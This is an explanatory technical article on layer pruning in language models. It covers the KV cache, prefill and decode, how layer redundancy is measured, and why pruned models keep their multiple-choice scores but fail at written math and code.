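# Do deep layers matter for reading a prompt or for writing the reply? Evidence from layer pruning in language models

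## How a language model reads a prompt and writes a reply

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It processes the whole prompt at once, then generates a reply piece by piece, using the same stack of a few dozen layers for both. The deep layers are those nearest the output, usually the last third to half of the stack. It is unclear whether they help the model read the prompt, write the reply, or both. Researchers have tested this by removing deep layers during one stage and keeping them during the other, and several groups report that a model can process its prompt without many of them. To judge these experiments, a reader needs to know what a layer computes, what the model keeps from its prompt, and how removing a layer affects the rest of the network.

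### Tokens, hidden states and layers

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of more than 100,000 entries. A lookup table turns each token into a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers. This vector is the token's hidden state. It travels up through the layers, and each layer adds something to it. He, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *POP*, write the work of one layer as two updates, which in simplified notation are:

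y = x + Attn(x, K, V)

x′ = y + FFN(y)

x is the hidden state that enters the layer, and x′ is the one that leaves it. Attn is the attention step, the only step that moves information between tokens. FFN is a feed-forward network, which transforms each token's vector separately. Both steps also rescale their input, which the equations leave out. Since each step adds its output to the vector, the hidden state after the last layer equals the token's starting vector plus the updates from all the layers.

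For attention, the layer multiplies each token's incoming hidden state by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value vector. It takes the dot product of the current token's query with the key of each token it can attend to, turns these scores into weights that sum to one, and returns the weighted average of the values. The attention step computes softmax(qKᵀ/√d)V, where q is the query, K and V are the stacked keys and values, and d is the number of entries in a key. Real layers run many of these operations in parallel, but that doesn't affect what follows.

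Attention in these models is causal, meaning that each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. Later text therefore doesn't change the hidden states of earlier tokens, so the model can compute their keys and values once and store them. This store, called the KV cache, holds one key and one value per token in each layer. A token's key and value in a given layer depend only on the hidden state that enters that layer, so the model can compute them without running the layer's own attention or feed-forward step.

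After the last layer, a matrix converts the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. The program then either picks the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draws one at random according to the probabilities (sampling).

### A short prompt, step by step

A model with 32 layers might split the prompt "The capital of France is" into five tokens, one per word. In the first stage, prefill, the model processes all five tokens together. The first layer computes a query, a key and a value for each token and stores the keys and values in the KV cache. Each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it, so "The" attends to one token, "France" to four and "is" to all five. After the feed-forward step, five updated hidden states go to the second layer, which repeats the procedure with its own matrices. After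 the last layer, the cache holds 5 × 32 = 160 keys and 160 values.

Each of the five finished hidden states could yield a prediction, but only that of "is", the last prompt token, is needed now. The hidden state of "of", for example, would predict the word after "The capital of", which the prompt already contains. The hidden state of "is" gives the probabilities for the sixth token, and "Paris" is the most probable. As Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shallow Encoding Emits Deep Memories*, the other four tokens went through all the layers only to leave their entries in the cache. The last prompt token is processed during prefill, but its hidden state is used to predict the first token of the reply. For this reason, He and colleagues count it as the first step of the second stage, and it matters a good deal which stage an experiment assigns it to.

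The second stage is decode. Its first step takes one token as input, "Paris". In each layer the model computes a query, key and value for "Paris", appends the key and value to the cache, and runs attention over six entries, five from the prompt and the new one. Across the 32 layers, this step stores 32 new keys and reads 192, and it stores and reads the same numbers of values. The model then uses the final hidden state of "Paris" to predict a full stop. The next decode step takes the full stop as input, stores another 32 keys, reads 7 × 32 = 224, and predicts a marker that ends the reply.

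The four tokens before "is" do not go through the network again after prefill, so the decode steps can use only what the cache holds about them. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore describes prefill as an encoding process, since its purpose is to build the cache and not to produce text, even though it uses the same network that predicts tokens. Prefill can process all its tokens in parallel because the whole prompt is there from the start, whereas the second decode step cannot begin until the first has produced its token.

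Many recent models are hybrids, in which only some layers use attention. The others are recurrent layers, which use each token to update a fixed-size memory instead of storing a separate key and value for it. In Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, one of the hybrids that Ma and colleagues study, every fourth layer uses attention and the rest are recurrent. Its recurrent memories take 113.2 megabytes per request regardless of text length, about as much as the attention cache for 4,500 tokens. Prefill has to fill these memories too, so the distinction between the stages also applies to hybrids.

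### Why engineers treat the stages separately

A processor has to fetch each of the model's weights from memory before it can compute with it. Each weight commonly occupies two bytes and is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, so decoding a single reply performs about one operation per byte fetched. Prefill uses each fetched weight for every token of the prompt, so a 1,000-token prompt gets roughly 1,000 operations per byte. This ratio is called arithmetic intensity. A chip's ridge point is its peak number of operations per second divided by the number of bytes it can fetch per second. Processing speed is limited by memory when arithmetic intensity is below the ridge point, and by arithmetic when it is above.

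Prefill crosses that line at about 1,000 tokens, according to *HBM Is Not All You Need* (2026). In its measurements on an NVIDIA A100, with four models of different sizes, prefill of about 4,000 tokens left some 97% of the memory bandwidth idle. Decode has the opposite problem. Servers ease it by batching, that is, by generating replies for many users at once, so that each fetched weight serves more tokens, as *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains. But batching does not help with the KV cache, because every user's request has its own. Ma and colleagues put this into a lower bound for the time of one decode step:

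time ≥ (W + B × Q) / memory bandwidth

W is the bytes of weights the step reads, B is the number of requests in the batch, and Q is the bytes of stored memory the step moves for each request. The total stored memory moved therefore grows with the batch. In a worked case from *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026), decoding a batch of 64 requests performs about 11 operations per byte moved, on a chip where arithmetic becomes the limit only at 74. When memory transfers run at 80% of their maximum rate, the arithmetic units run at 12% of theirs.

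The rule has exceptions. *SPAD* (2025), a proposal for separate prefill and decode chips, finds that memory speed matters more for prefill when the prompt is very short, around 64 tokens, or very long, and that arithmetic speed begins to matter for decode in large batches. Still, hardware trends are sharpening the usual contrast. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, note that the arithmetic speed of NVIDIA's chips rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold. Operators now often run the two stages on different servers and pass the KV cache from one to the other.

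Users experience prefill as the wait before the first word. In *PrefixBench-H100*, Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026) timed this wait for a model of 7.6 billion parameters on one NVIDIA H100. Adding a passage of 8,192 tokens to the front of the prompt raised the median from 25 to 345 milliseconds. When the server had kept the passage's KV cache from an earlier request, the wait was 53 milliseconds. Agents and document search routinely produce long prompts like this. Skipping layers for prompt tokens would save arithmetic, which is the bottleneck in prefill, so engineers have a practical reason to ask how many layers a model needs to read a prompt.

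### Removing a layer and scoring the damage

Removing a layer means passing the hidden state through unchanged, so x′ = x. The network still runs because every layer's input and output are vectors of the same length. But the final sum now lacks that layer's two updates, and the layers above receive inputs unlike those they received in training. If the layer is removed for every token, its part of the KV cache is not needed. If it is removed only for the prompt, the generated tokens still pass through it and need keys and values for the prompt at that layer, which the experimenter must supply in some other way.

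Some studies prune parts of layers instead of whole layers. *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) includes experiments that remove only the attention steps or only the feed-forward steps of chosen layers. Weight pruning leaves all layers in place and sets individual weights to zero.

Researchers can score the damage from pruning in several ways, and the results can differ widely. In a likelihood-scored test, the model receives a question with a few candidate answers and writes nothing. The experimenter computes the probability that the model assigns to each candidate and counts the item as correct if the right one ranks first. Longer candidates tend to get lower probabilities, so He and colleagues normalise by length in *POP*. For the question "When were the Azores discovered?", the model passes if "Around 1427" scores higher than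 the wrong dates.

In open-ended generation, the model has to write the answer itself. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave a model the same questions in both formats, before and after setting half of its weights to zero. On the Azores question, the pruned model still chose the right candidate, but when it had to write the answer, it wrote "the 15th century", which was marked wrong. The year 1427 is in the 15th century, so the answer was more imprecise than false, and open-ended scores depend on how the grader treats such answers. Pruning can also make the output incoherent. He, Sun and colleagues gave a model a school math problem about someone who sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May. The intact model answered 72. With eight feed-forward steps removed, it produced a loop of words that begins "the result of first you and your a year".

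Open-ended generation is a harder test than a likelihood-scored one because the right answer has to score higher than the rest of the vocabulary, not just three other candidates. Each generated token also becomes input, so one bad token can spoil everything after it. Likelihood-scored tests don't correspond exactly to prefill, or open-ended tests to decode, because ranking candidates also requires predictions from the model's last layers.

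Scores of both kinds measure what the model can do. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) sets them apart from distance measures, which register how far a changed model has moved from the original, for better or worse. The usual one is KL divergence. The experimenter runs both models over the same text, so that they have identical context at every position, and compares their next-token probabilities. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, gives the standard formula, where p is the original's probability for token v at position t, q is the changed model's, and T is the number of positions:

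KL = (1/T) Σₜ Σᵥ pₜ(v) ln( pₜ(v) / qₜ(v) )

The divergence is measured in nats and is zero when the two models are identical. Suppose that only two continuations of "The capital of France is" are possible, "Paris" and "a". If the original model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the changed model gives 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence at that position is 0.23 nats, and greedy decoding still produces "Paris". If the original gives 0.51 and 0.49 and the changed model gives 0.49 and 0.51, the divergence is 0.0008 nats, but greedy decoding now produces "a".

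KL therefore gives only a rough idea of how many words change. Felicio measured 802 altered copies of 19 models and found that the share of positions where the top token changes is roughly proportional to the square root of KL, but the multiplier varies about fourfold between models and texts. At 0.01 nats, the top token changes at 1.3% to 5.7% of positions. Rounding a model's weights to four bits, a common way to shrink it, produced a median KL of 0.108 nats in the same study. KL is also measured with both models run over a fixed text, so it does not capture how a model continues from its own mistakes. Ma and colleagues report KL together with scores on eleven exams.

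## What survives and what fails when layers are removed for every token

Most work on pruning removes the same layers for every token, prompt and reply alike. This uniform pruning harms some abilities much more than others. A model that has lost a quarter of its layers may still answer multiple-choice questions almost as accurately as before, yet fail nearly every school math problem that it has to solve in writing. Interpreting such results requires knowing how the experimenters chose the layers, because different criteria select different layers.

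### Three measures of redundancy

A layer is redundant if the model works about as well without it. The cheapest test for this removes nothing. It compares the hidden state that enters a layer with the one that leaves it, on the assumption that a layer which hardly changes its input hardly matters. The usual comparison is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

cos(x, x′) = (x · x′) / (‖x‖ ‖x′‖)

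Here ‖x‖ is the length, or norm, of x, and the cosine is 1 when both vectors point the same way. *ShortGPT* (2024), which gave its name to a widely used pruning method, defines a layer's Block Influence as one minus this cosine, averaged over many tokens. The method removes the layers with the lowest values. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, use the angle itself, scaled so that opposite directions are at distance 1:

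d(x, x′) = (1/π) arccos( cos(x, x′) )

If a layer turns the hidden state by 18 degrees, the cosine between its input and output is 0.95, its Block Influence is 0.05 and its angular distance is 0.10. The same formula works for several consecutive layers if x is the input of the first and x′ is the output of the last.

Deleting a layer and testing the model again is slower but more direct. Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, express the damage as a share of the intact model's lead over guessing:

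relevance = 1 − (accuracy without the layer − chance) / (intact accuracy − chance)

On a test with four options, guessing scores 25% on average. If deleting a layer lowers accuracy from 65% to 45%, the layer's relevance is 1 − (45 − 25)/(65 − 25) = 0.5. A relevance of 1 means accuracy falls to chance without the layer, and a negative relevance means the model does better without it.

In practice, pruning deletes a whole block of layers, and adding up the effects of deleting each layer alone does not reliably predict the result. Two layers may do similar work, so the model can lose either one but not both. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, therefore use one-layer deletions only to diagnose what goes wrong, and test larger cuts separately.

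Deleting a layer can greatly reduce accuracy even if the layer barely changes the hidden state's direction. Layer 16 of the open model OLMo looks expendable because its input and output have high cosine similarity. But when Hinostroza and colleagues deleted it, accuracy fell by 66% on average across ten datasets, and on one set of science questions the model did no better than guessing. This happens because later layers can amplify a small change. Suppose the hidden state is (100, 0) and a layer adds 1 to the second entry. The vector turns by about half a degree, and the cosine is 0.99995. If the next layer uses only the second entry and multiplies it by 1,000, the model's answer depends entirely on that small change.

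Hinostroza and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any dataset, they can construct a model that answers every question correctly but falls to zero accuracy when the layer with the lowest cosine score is deleted. The mismatch is less extreme in real models, but the two measures still agree poorly. The correlation between a layer's cosine score and the change in accuracy after its deletion had an absolute value of 0.46 in Pythia, 0.23 in Mistral and 0.15 in OLMo. A layer's relevance also varies with the task. Without layer 14, OLMo loses about 41% of its accuracy on a set of math instructions and about 1% on a set of coding instructions.

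Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, found the same kind of disagreement in Qwen3-8B. Layer 7 ranked as the most expendable by a measure of similarity between layers, and deleting it raised perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) by 9.6%. Layer 17 ranked as the most expendable by a test that swaps the weights of two layers and measures the KL divergence of the output, and deleting it raised perplexity by only 2.5%. A pruned model may therefore fail either because the experimenter removed too many layers or because they removed the wrong ones.

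### Up to half the layers gone

Much of the interest in deep layers goes back to an experiment by Gromov and colleagues, who pruned seven models from the Llama-2, Qwen, Mistral and Phi families, with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters and 32 to 80 layers. To remove n layers, they measured the angular distance across every run of n consecutive layers, deleted the run with the smallest distance, and joined the layers on either side. To heal the model, they rounded its weights to four bits and trained small added matrices on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text, which can be done on a single 40-gigabyte GPU.

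The main test was MMLU, which has four-option exam questions on many subjects. As more layers were removed, accuracy stayed nearly flat and then dropped abruptly to the level of random guessing. The drop came when 45% to 55% of the layers had been removed in the Llama-2 models, 35% in Mistral-7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in the Qwen models. Healing delayed the drop only slightly. Accuracy followed a similar pattern on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage.

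The distances were smallest among the deep layers, except that blocks of consecutive layers that included the last one had some of the largest. Gromov and colleagues therefore also tried deleting the deepest layers but keeping the last one, which requires no measurement. This failed quickly without healing, but with healing it did about as well as choosing layers by distance. That suggests the fine-tuning mainly repaired the connection between the layers on either side of the gap and did not teach the model anything new.

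They suggested that either training fails to make proper use of the deep layers, or the shallow layers hold most of the knowledge that such questions test. The second explanation leaves room for deep layers to do other work, and the loss on ordinary web text indicates that they do. After healing, this loss rose slowly and steadily with each layer removed, from the first removal through the point where MMLU accuracy collapsed.

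To find out what else the deep layers might do, Gromov and colleagues gave Llama-2-70B three more tests. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems that the model solves in writing, accuracy fell as soon as they removed any layers. It also fell immediately on HellaSwag, where the model only has to choose the most plausible of four continuations. But when the model wrote out its reasoning before answering MMLU questions, accuracy initially held up as layers were removed, much as it did without the reasoning. They took these results as initial evidence that deep layers serve reasoning, and that generating many tokens does not in itself break a pruned model.

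Both parts of that inference are open to doubt. The intact model scored about 43% on MMLU with written reasoning and about 69% without, so the reasoning did not help it even before pruning, and the test gives little evidence about whether useful reasoning survives. Hinostroza and colleagues ranked the layers of Llama-3-8B by the accuracy lost on HellaSwag's training questions, and kept more than 75% accuracy on the task with 22% of the layers removed. Some of the immediate fall in HellaSwag accuracy may therefore come from choosing layers by angle, although the two experiments used different models.

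### Why deep layers look redundant

The hidden state tends to grow longer with depth because each layer adds to it. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives the simplest form of the argument, in which every layer adds a vector of length 1 in an independent direction. The expected squared length after L layers is then L, so the hidden state has a length of about √L, and the next layer's addition is only 1/√L as long. Such an addition turns the hidden state by 27 degrees after 4 layers but by only 7 degrees after 64, so the cosine similarity between a layer's input and output rises from 0.89 to 0.99. A criterion that removes the layers with the highest cosine similarity would therefore remove the deep ones, even though every layer contributes the same amount.

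Real layers are not independent, but most current models rescale the hidden state before each attention and feed-forward step, so a layer's output does not grow just because its input has grown. For these models, *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) derives that the variance of the hidden state grows linearly with the number of layers, and concludes that layers near the output affect the result much less than earlier layers.

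A model could compensate by learning larger weights in its deep layers, but training usually discourages this through weight decay, a penalty that pulls weights towards zero. Both *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) and *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) give this as a reason why deep layers contribute relatively less. The first paper's measurements fit this explanation. The hidden state grows rapidly, while the relative contribution of each step holds steady through the first half of the network and drops around the middle. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) reports the same hidden-state growth in models trained at several depths, although the outputs of the attention and feed-forward steps grow only moderately.

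Researchers call this growth the curse of depth. As *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* (2026) summarizes it, the growth makes deep layers behave increasingly like copies of their input, though they still use compute. Srivastava and Kanan (2026), in *LayerRoPE*, dispute that the growth is a defect. They found it in 16 models from nine families and argue that it encodes a layer's position in the stack, because the learned scaling factor at a layer's input grows and changes direction with depth. On either view, the growth helps explain why deep layers score low on Block Influence. The model may still need these layers, because a small change in the hidden state's direction can change which token the model ranks highest.

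### Choosing an answer and writing one

*ShortGPT* reports that a model can keep about 90% of its performance after losing about 25% of its parameters, but that figure depends heavily on the tests used. *POP* uses ShortGPT as a baseline, along with SliceGPT, which keeps every layer but cuts rows and columns out of the weight matrices. The table gives some of their scores in percent. MMLU and HellaSwag are likelihood-scored, while GSM8K and HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, require the model to write its answers.

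| Model | Version | MMLU | HellaSwag | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | intact | 68.33 | 79.50 | 79.68 | 68.29 |
| | ShortGPT, 25% | 65.80 | 61.93 | 0.38 | 0.00 |
| | SliceGPT, 25% | 34.97 | 51.19 | 0.91 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | intact | 74.95 | 76.60 | 81.50 | 92.07 |
| | ShortGPT, 25% | 33.85 | 48.24 | 0.83 | 0.00 |
| | SliceGPT, 25% | 39.16 | 44.50 | 13.95 | 17.68 |
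| Gemma-3-12B | intact | 71.46 | 81.96 | 73.62 | 82.32 |
| | ShortGPT, 25% | 23.81 | 30.32 | 0.91 | 0.00 |
| | SliceGPT, 25% | 22.95 | 34.12 | 1.67 | 0.00 |

When ShortGPT removes layers from Llama-3.1-8B, the model loses less than three points on MMLU, which is multiple-choice, but almost its entire score on GSM8K, where it has to write out an answer. This is the most striking case, but it isn't typical. The same model loses about a third of its lead over guessing on HellaSwag, another multiple-choice test. On MMLU, Qwen3-VL-8B falls to 33.85 and Gemma-3-12B falls to the level of guessing. The pruned Qwen3-VL-8B still scores 53.07 on RealWorldQA, an open-ended test with short questions about photographs, against 69.67 for the intact model. So whether a test is multiple-choice or open-ended does not by itself determine how well a pruned model does.

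MMLU and GSM8K differ in their questions as well as their format. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) varied only the format. They deleted one layer at a time from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and scored each version on MMLU twice, once by the probabilities of the options and once by the answer that the model generated. Only the earliest layers mattered much when they scored by probability, but accuracy on generated answers also dropped substantially when they deleted middle or deep layers. This is good evidence that the format matters apart from the content, and it agrees with what Wen and colleagues saw when they set individual weights to zero.

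Shrestha and colleagues also deleted single layers, from Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and had the models write all their answers. On GSM8K and on HumanEval+, a more rigorously checked version of HumanEval, certain deletions caused sharp drops. The depth of these critical layers varied between models. Deleting other layers, including some early ones in Qwen and some deep ones in Llama, had little effect. On XSUM, where the model summarises news articles, most deletions hardly mattered. Summarising also requires generating text, so a model can lose a layer and still generate text well.

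### What fine-tuning repairs

Healing trains a pruned model to work without its missing layers, but it did not close the gap between multiple-choice and written answers in tests by Shrestha and colleagues. They removed about a quarter of the layers from several models, then fine-tuned each one on answers generated by its own intact version, which worked better than fine-tuning on ready-made answers. At best, Llama-3.1-8B regained 91.4% of its original accuracy on seven multiple-choice tests and 63.4% of its original scores on four tests with written answers. Mistral-7B regained no more than 11% of its score on XSUM, a summarization test, under any of the fine-tuning recipes, so a model that can still summarize after a single deletion may not be able to after a larger cut.

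They then made the conditions as favorable as they could by training all the weights of the pruned models on 53,806 solutions to GSM8K training problems and testing the models on GSM8K. Llama's score rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% before pruning. Qwen's rose from 2.1% to 65.2%, compared with 89.4%. Mistral's reached only 11.3%, compared with 46.1%.

More training does not necessarily solve the problem. Minitron-4B-Depth is a publicly released model made by removing half the layers of Llama-3.1-8B and training the rest on about 94 billion tokens to imitate the original. After Shrestha and colleagues fine-tuned it further, it scored 23.9% on GSM8K, about half of the baseline. Its developers report better results after several more stages of training, and Shrestha and colleagues do not claim that recovery is impossible. The gap is easier to avoid when fewer layers are removed.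 After losing two layers, the models Shrestha and colleagues tested kept about 85% to 90% of their performance and ran 1.1 to 1.15 times as fast.

### A coarse ranking may be enough

One explanation for the gap is that a model can rank a few options correctly even if its probabilities for the rest of the vocabulary are badly off. He, Sun and colleagues support this with an approximation for the divergence that pruning causes:

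KL ≈ Var(Δz) / (2T²)

Δz is the change in each token's score before the softmax, and T is the temperature, normally 1. The variance weights each token by its original probability, so the divergence comes mainly from uneven changes among likely tokens. Adding the same amount to every score has no effect. If two tokens have a probability of 0.5 each and pruning moves their scores by +0.2 and −0.2, the variance is 0.04 and the divergence is about 0.02 nats. In the multiple-choice prompts examined, the option letters were mostly in the tail of the distribution, where pruning shifted probabilities less, and their order often stayed the same.

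Removing eight feed-forward steps from Mistral-7B lowered its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, from 62.1% to 59.1%, but its GSM8K score fell from 48.4% to zero and its NQ-Open score from 27.9% to 2.0%. NQ-Open answers are short facts that need neither a long reply nor a chain of reasoning. The drop on NQ-Open fits the view that picking from the whole vocabulary is harder than picking from a list, although its questions also differ from those in MMLU.

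Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions*, examined at which layer the correct option overtakes the wrong ones. They applied the model's final normalization and output matrix to the hidden state after each layer, then computed a decision margin, which is the score of the correct option minus the highest score of a wrong one, averaged over questions. The margin stayed negative through the early layers and then abruptly turned positive, around layer 18 in Llama3-8B, layer 19 in Llama2-7B and layer 30 in Qwen3-4B. In roughly the first 13 layers of Llama3-8B, the same option scored highest for nearly every question. Over the next five layers, the choices spread across the options.

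They call the layers before the switch the silent phase and those after it the decisive phase. Removing layers from the decisive phase shrank the margin but left it positive. Once layers were also removed from the silent phase, the margin stayed negative all the way to the output. That would account for the flat stretch and sudden drop that Gromov and colleagues saw. It also fits the differences between models, since the decisive phase takes up about 40% of the depth in the two Llama models but only 17% in Qwen3-4B, which collapses after much smaller cuts. Across models and tasks, the depth of the switch correlated at −0.96 with the share of layers that the model could lose. Fine-tuning a pruned Llama3-8B strengthened the margin when 37.5% of the layers had been removed, but could not restore the switch when 40.6% had been removed.

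If the right option is already ahead by layer 18, the later layers add little on a multiple-choice test, which would help explain why pruned models can still choose correctly. But Shi and colleagues studied only multiple-choice questions, so their account doesn't explain why pruned models fail at writing. Pruning can also make models worse at choosing from a short list. Shrestha and colleagues gave models prompts such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?" and compared only the probabilities of the ten digits as the first token of the answer. With a quarter of the layers removed, accuracy fell to 29% on average across three model families. Minitron scored 13%, while the unpruned Llama scored 58%.

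### Small errors may compound

Another explanation is that errors build up as the model writes. Suppose a pruned model has a 1% chance of making an unrecoverable mistake at each token. A one-token answer is then right 99% of the time, a 100-token answer 37% of the time, and a 1,000-token answer almost never. This is a crude estimate, because real models can correct some of their mistakes.

He, Sun and colleagues compared Qwen-2.5-7B with a version that had eight attention steps removed. The altered model's first output was much closer to the original's than its later ones were. They attribute this both to the altered model mishandling the current token and to its attending to a KV cache that it filled during earlier faulty steps. Once the two models have written different tokens, their inputs differ as well. However, two good answers in different words would also drift apart by this measure,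 and the step-by-step comparison uses a single prompt.

Accuracy on long problems is a better test. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, pruned two models that reason at length before answering, Qwen3-8B and s1.1-7B. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU fell gradually as ShortGPT removed more layers. On AIME24, a set of thirty competition math problems that take thousands of tokens of reasoning, its accuracy dropped sharply after one layer was removed and was near zero once 10% of the layers were gone. Intact reasoning models do better with larger token budgets, but with two or three layers removed, raising the budget from 512 to as many as 8,192 tokens no longer helped much. Allowing up to 32 attempts per problem did not bring accuracy back to the intact model's level either.

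Removing a single layer hurt the smaller s1.1-7B more than Qwen3-8B. With one layer removed, Qwen3-8B still generally improved with longer thinking, and at the largest thinking budget it solved close to half of the AIME24 problems, averaged over three pruning methods.

Many of the failed answers looped. In one, the model found the right prime and then repeated "17 divides 83521-17" over and over. Wang and colleagues counted a text as looping if any sequence of 30 tokens occurred at least ten times. The intact s1.1-7B looped in 30% of its texts, and in 83% after ShortGPT removed one layer. For Qwen3-8B, the share rose from 10% to 40% with one layer removed and to 100% with two. Loops would be expected if errors compound, since each repetition makes the next more likely.

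Fine-tuning nearly eliminated the loops, but the models still reasoned badly, and their deficit grew with the length of the reasoning. Penalising repeated tokens made the results worse. At the strongest setting, the accuracy of Qwen3-8B with one layer removed fell from 48% to 12%. Shrestha and colleagues found that either looping or failure can occur without the other. Deleting layers near those whose removal hurt Qwen and Llama most on math and code left the text largely fluent. Deleting layer 24 of Mistral caused a great deal of repetition but didn't hurt its scores, because the model gave a valid answer before it started repeating itself.

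Compounding therefore explains part of the gap, and a larger part as replies get longer. It cannot explain the result on the arithmetic test, because the model produces only one token there.

### Some computations may need the missing layers

The arithmetic results suggest that pruning can remove a specific skill. In an example from Shrestha and colleagues, a pruned model sets up a problem about egg-laying chickens correctly but then computes 32 × 6 as 364, which makes every later step wrong however well the model reasons. Code fails in a similar way. When they deleted layer 23 of Qwen-2.5-7B, the model produced far more programs with unbalanced parentheses. Summaries and multiple-choice questions depend less on such skills, which would help explain why performance on them drops less.

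Gromov and colleagues proposed that reasoning, in particular, needs the deep layers. Later deletion experiments support a weaker claim, that written math depends on particular layers scattered through the network, some of them deep. Song and colleagues found that removing layer 6, 23 or 35 lowers Qwen3-8B's GSM8K score by more than 50 points. Layer 6 is shallow, and layer 35 is the last layer, which other studies already treat as special. In Llama-3.1-8B, the deletions that hurt arithmetic most were near the middle, so the layers that matter vary from model to model. A criterion based on cosine similarity is poorly suited to finding them.

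No single explanation covers all the results. Multiple choice demands little of a model, which best explains why a pruned model can still pick the right answer to some MMLU questions from a list but can't write it. Compounding errors explain much of the failure in long chains of thought, and lost skills explain the failure in arithmetic. All three can affect a GSM8K answer, and we can't tell from a score of 0.38% how much each contributes.

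### Why the gap is not evidence about the two stages

Uniform pruning affects both prefill and decode in both kinds of test, so it cannot show that deep layers are dispensable for prefill and essential for decode, even though MMLU scores hold up and GSM8K scores do not. When Llama-3.1-8B is tested on MMLU with a quarter of its layers removed, the shortened network processes the question and also turns the last prompt token into probabilities for the options. Its good score means that both steps worked well enough for that purpose.

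When the shortened network reads a GSM8K problem and writes a solution, it may fail because it stored the problem badly in the KV cache, because it predicts badly from an adequate cache, or because each token it writes leaves a flawed entry for later tokens. All three would produce the same low score. Telling them apart requires removing layers for one stage, reading or writing, while keeping them for the other, as prefill-only pruning does.

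## The two jobs of a layer: storing a token and predicting the next one

The structure of the network gives a reason to expect that a model can do without more layers when reading its prompt than when writing its reply. A layer does two jobs for a token. It stores a key and a value that later tokens can read, and it helps turn the token's hidden state into a prediction of the next token. *Attend First, Consolidate Later* (Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2024) makes a similar distinction, describing a token's hidden state as input both to its own attention and to the attention of future tokens. For every prompt token except the last, only storing matters, because the next token is already given.

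### Keys and values are the only route

Tokens exchange information only through attention, so anything the model computes about "France" while processing the prompt must reach the reply as a key or a value in some layer. The final hidden state of "France" is not cached, so later tokens cannot attend to it.

A layer computes a token's key and value only from the hidden state that enters the layer, so the output of its attention and feed-forward steps can change only the keys and values of higher layers. In a model with L layers, layer ℓ's output for a prompt token can affect the keys and values of L − ℓ layers. In a 32-layer model, that is 31 layers for layer 1, two for layer 30 and none for layer 32. The last layer's attention and feed-forward output for a prompt token therefore has no effect on the reply, unless that token is the last one in the prompt.

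ochafik (2023) applied this in a code change for llama.cpp, a program that runs language models on ordinary computers. With the change, the last layer writes keys and values for every prompt token but finishes its work only for the last one. On a laptop processor, this gave a speedup of about 4% for a model with 7 billion parameters and 15% to 25% for some much smaller ones. The gain shrinks as models get deeper, because the last layer is then a smaller share of the work. It disappears when the user wants a prediction at every position, as in measuring perplexity, because the last layer must then finish its work for every token.

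### Three tokens, three layers

For example, a three-layer model given the prompt "Paris is in", with one token per word, predicts the next word from the final hidden state of "in". The table shows how each computation can influence that prediction.

| Layer | Computation | For "Paris" | For "is" | For "in" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | attention and feed-forward output | no influence | no influence | direct |
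| 3 | key and value | "in" reads them | "in" reads them | "in" reads them |
| 2 | attention and feed-forward output | through keys and values of layer 3 | through keys and values of layer 3 | direct |
| 2 | key and value | all three tokens read them | "is" and "in" read them | "in" reads them |
| 1 | attention and feed-forward output | through keys and values of layers 2 and 3 | through keys and values of layers 2 and 3 | direct |
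| 1 | key and value | all three tokens read them | "is" and "in" read them | "in" reads them |

The model computes 18 attention and feed-forward outputs, two for each token in each layer. Four of them have no influence on the reply: the two layer 3 outputs for "Paris" and the two for "is". The layer 3 attention output for "is" depends partly on the key and value of "Paris", but it is one of these four. An experimenter could replace all four with random numbers, and the model would assign the same probabilities to the next word and write the same reply.

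Replacing the output of layer 2 for "Paris" would matter only because it changes the key and value of "Paris" in layer 3. Replacing the output of layer 1 for "Paris" would have more effects. It would change the key and value of "Paris" in layer 2, where both "is" and "in" attend to them, and the resulting change to "is" would alter its own key and value in layer 3.

### Skipping ten layers of 32

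He et al. skip the last ten of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers, 23 to 32, for every prompt token except the final one. The split layer, where full processing of these tokens ends, is layer 22.

Layer 23 receives the same hidden state as in the intact model, so it still stores exact keys and values. Layers 24 to 32 don't store exact ones, because their proper inputs would have included the updates from the skipped layers. The experimenter has to fill their part of the cache another way, most simply by applying each layer's own key and value matrices to the output of layer 22. Skipping the output of layer 32 does no harm, since the model would not have used it. Skipping ten layers therefore changes the keys and values of nine. If the prompt has 1,001 tokens, the model saves 10,000 passes through a layer, of which the 1,000 through layer 32 could not have affected the reply.

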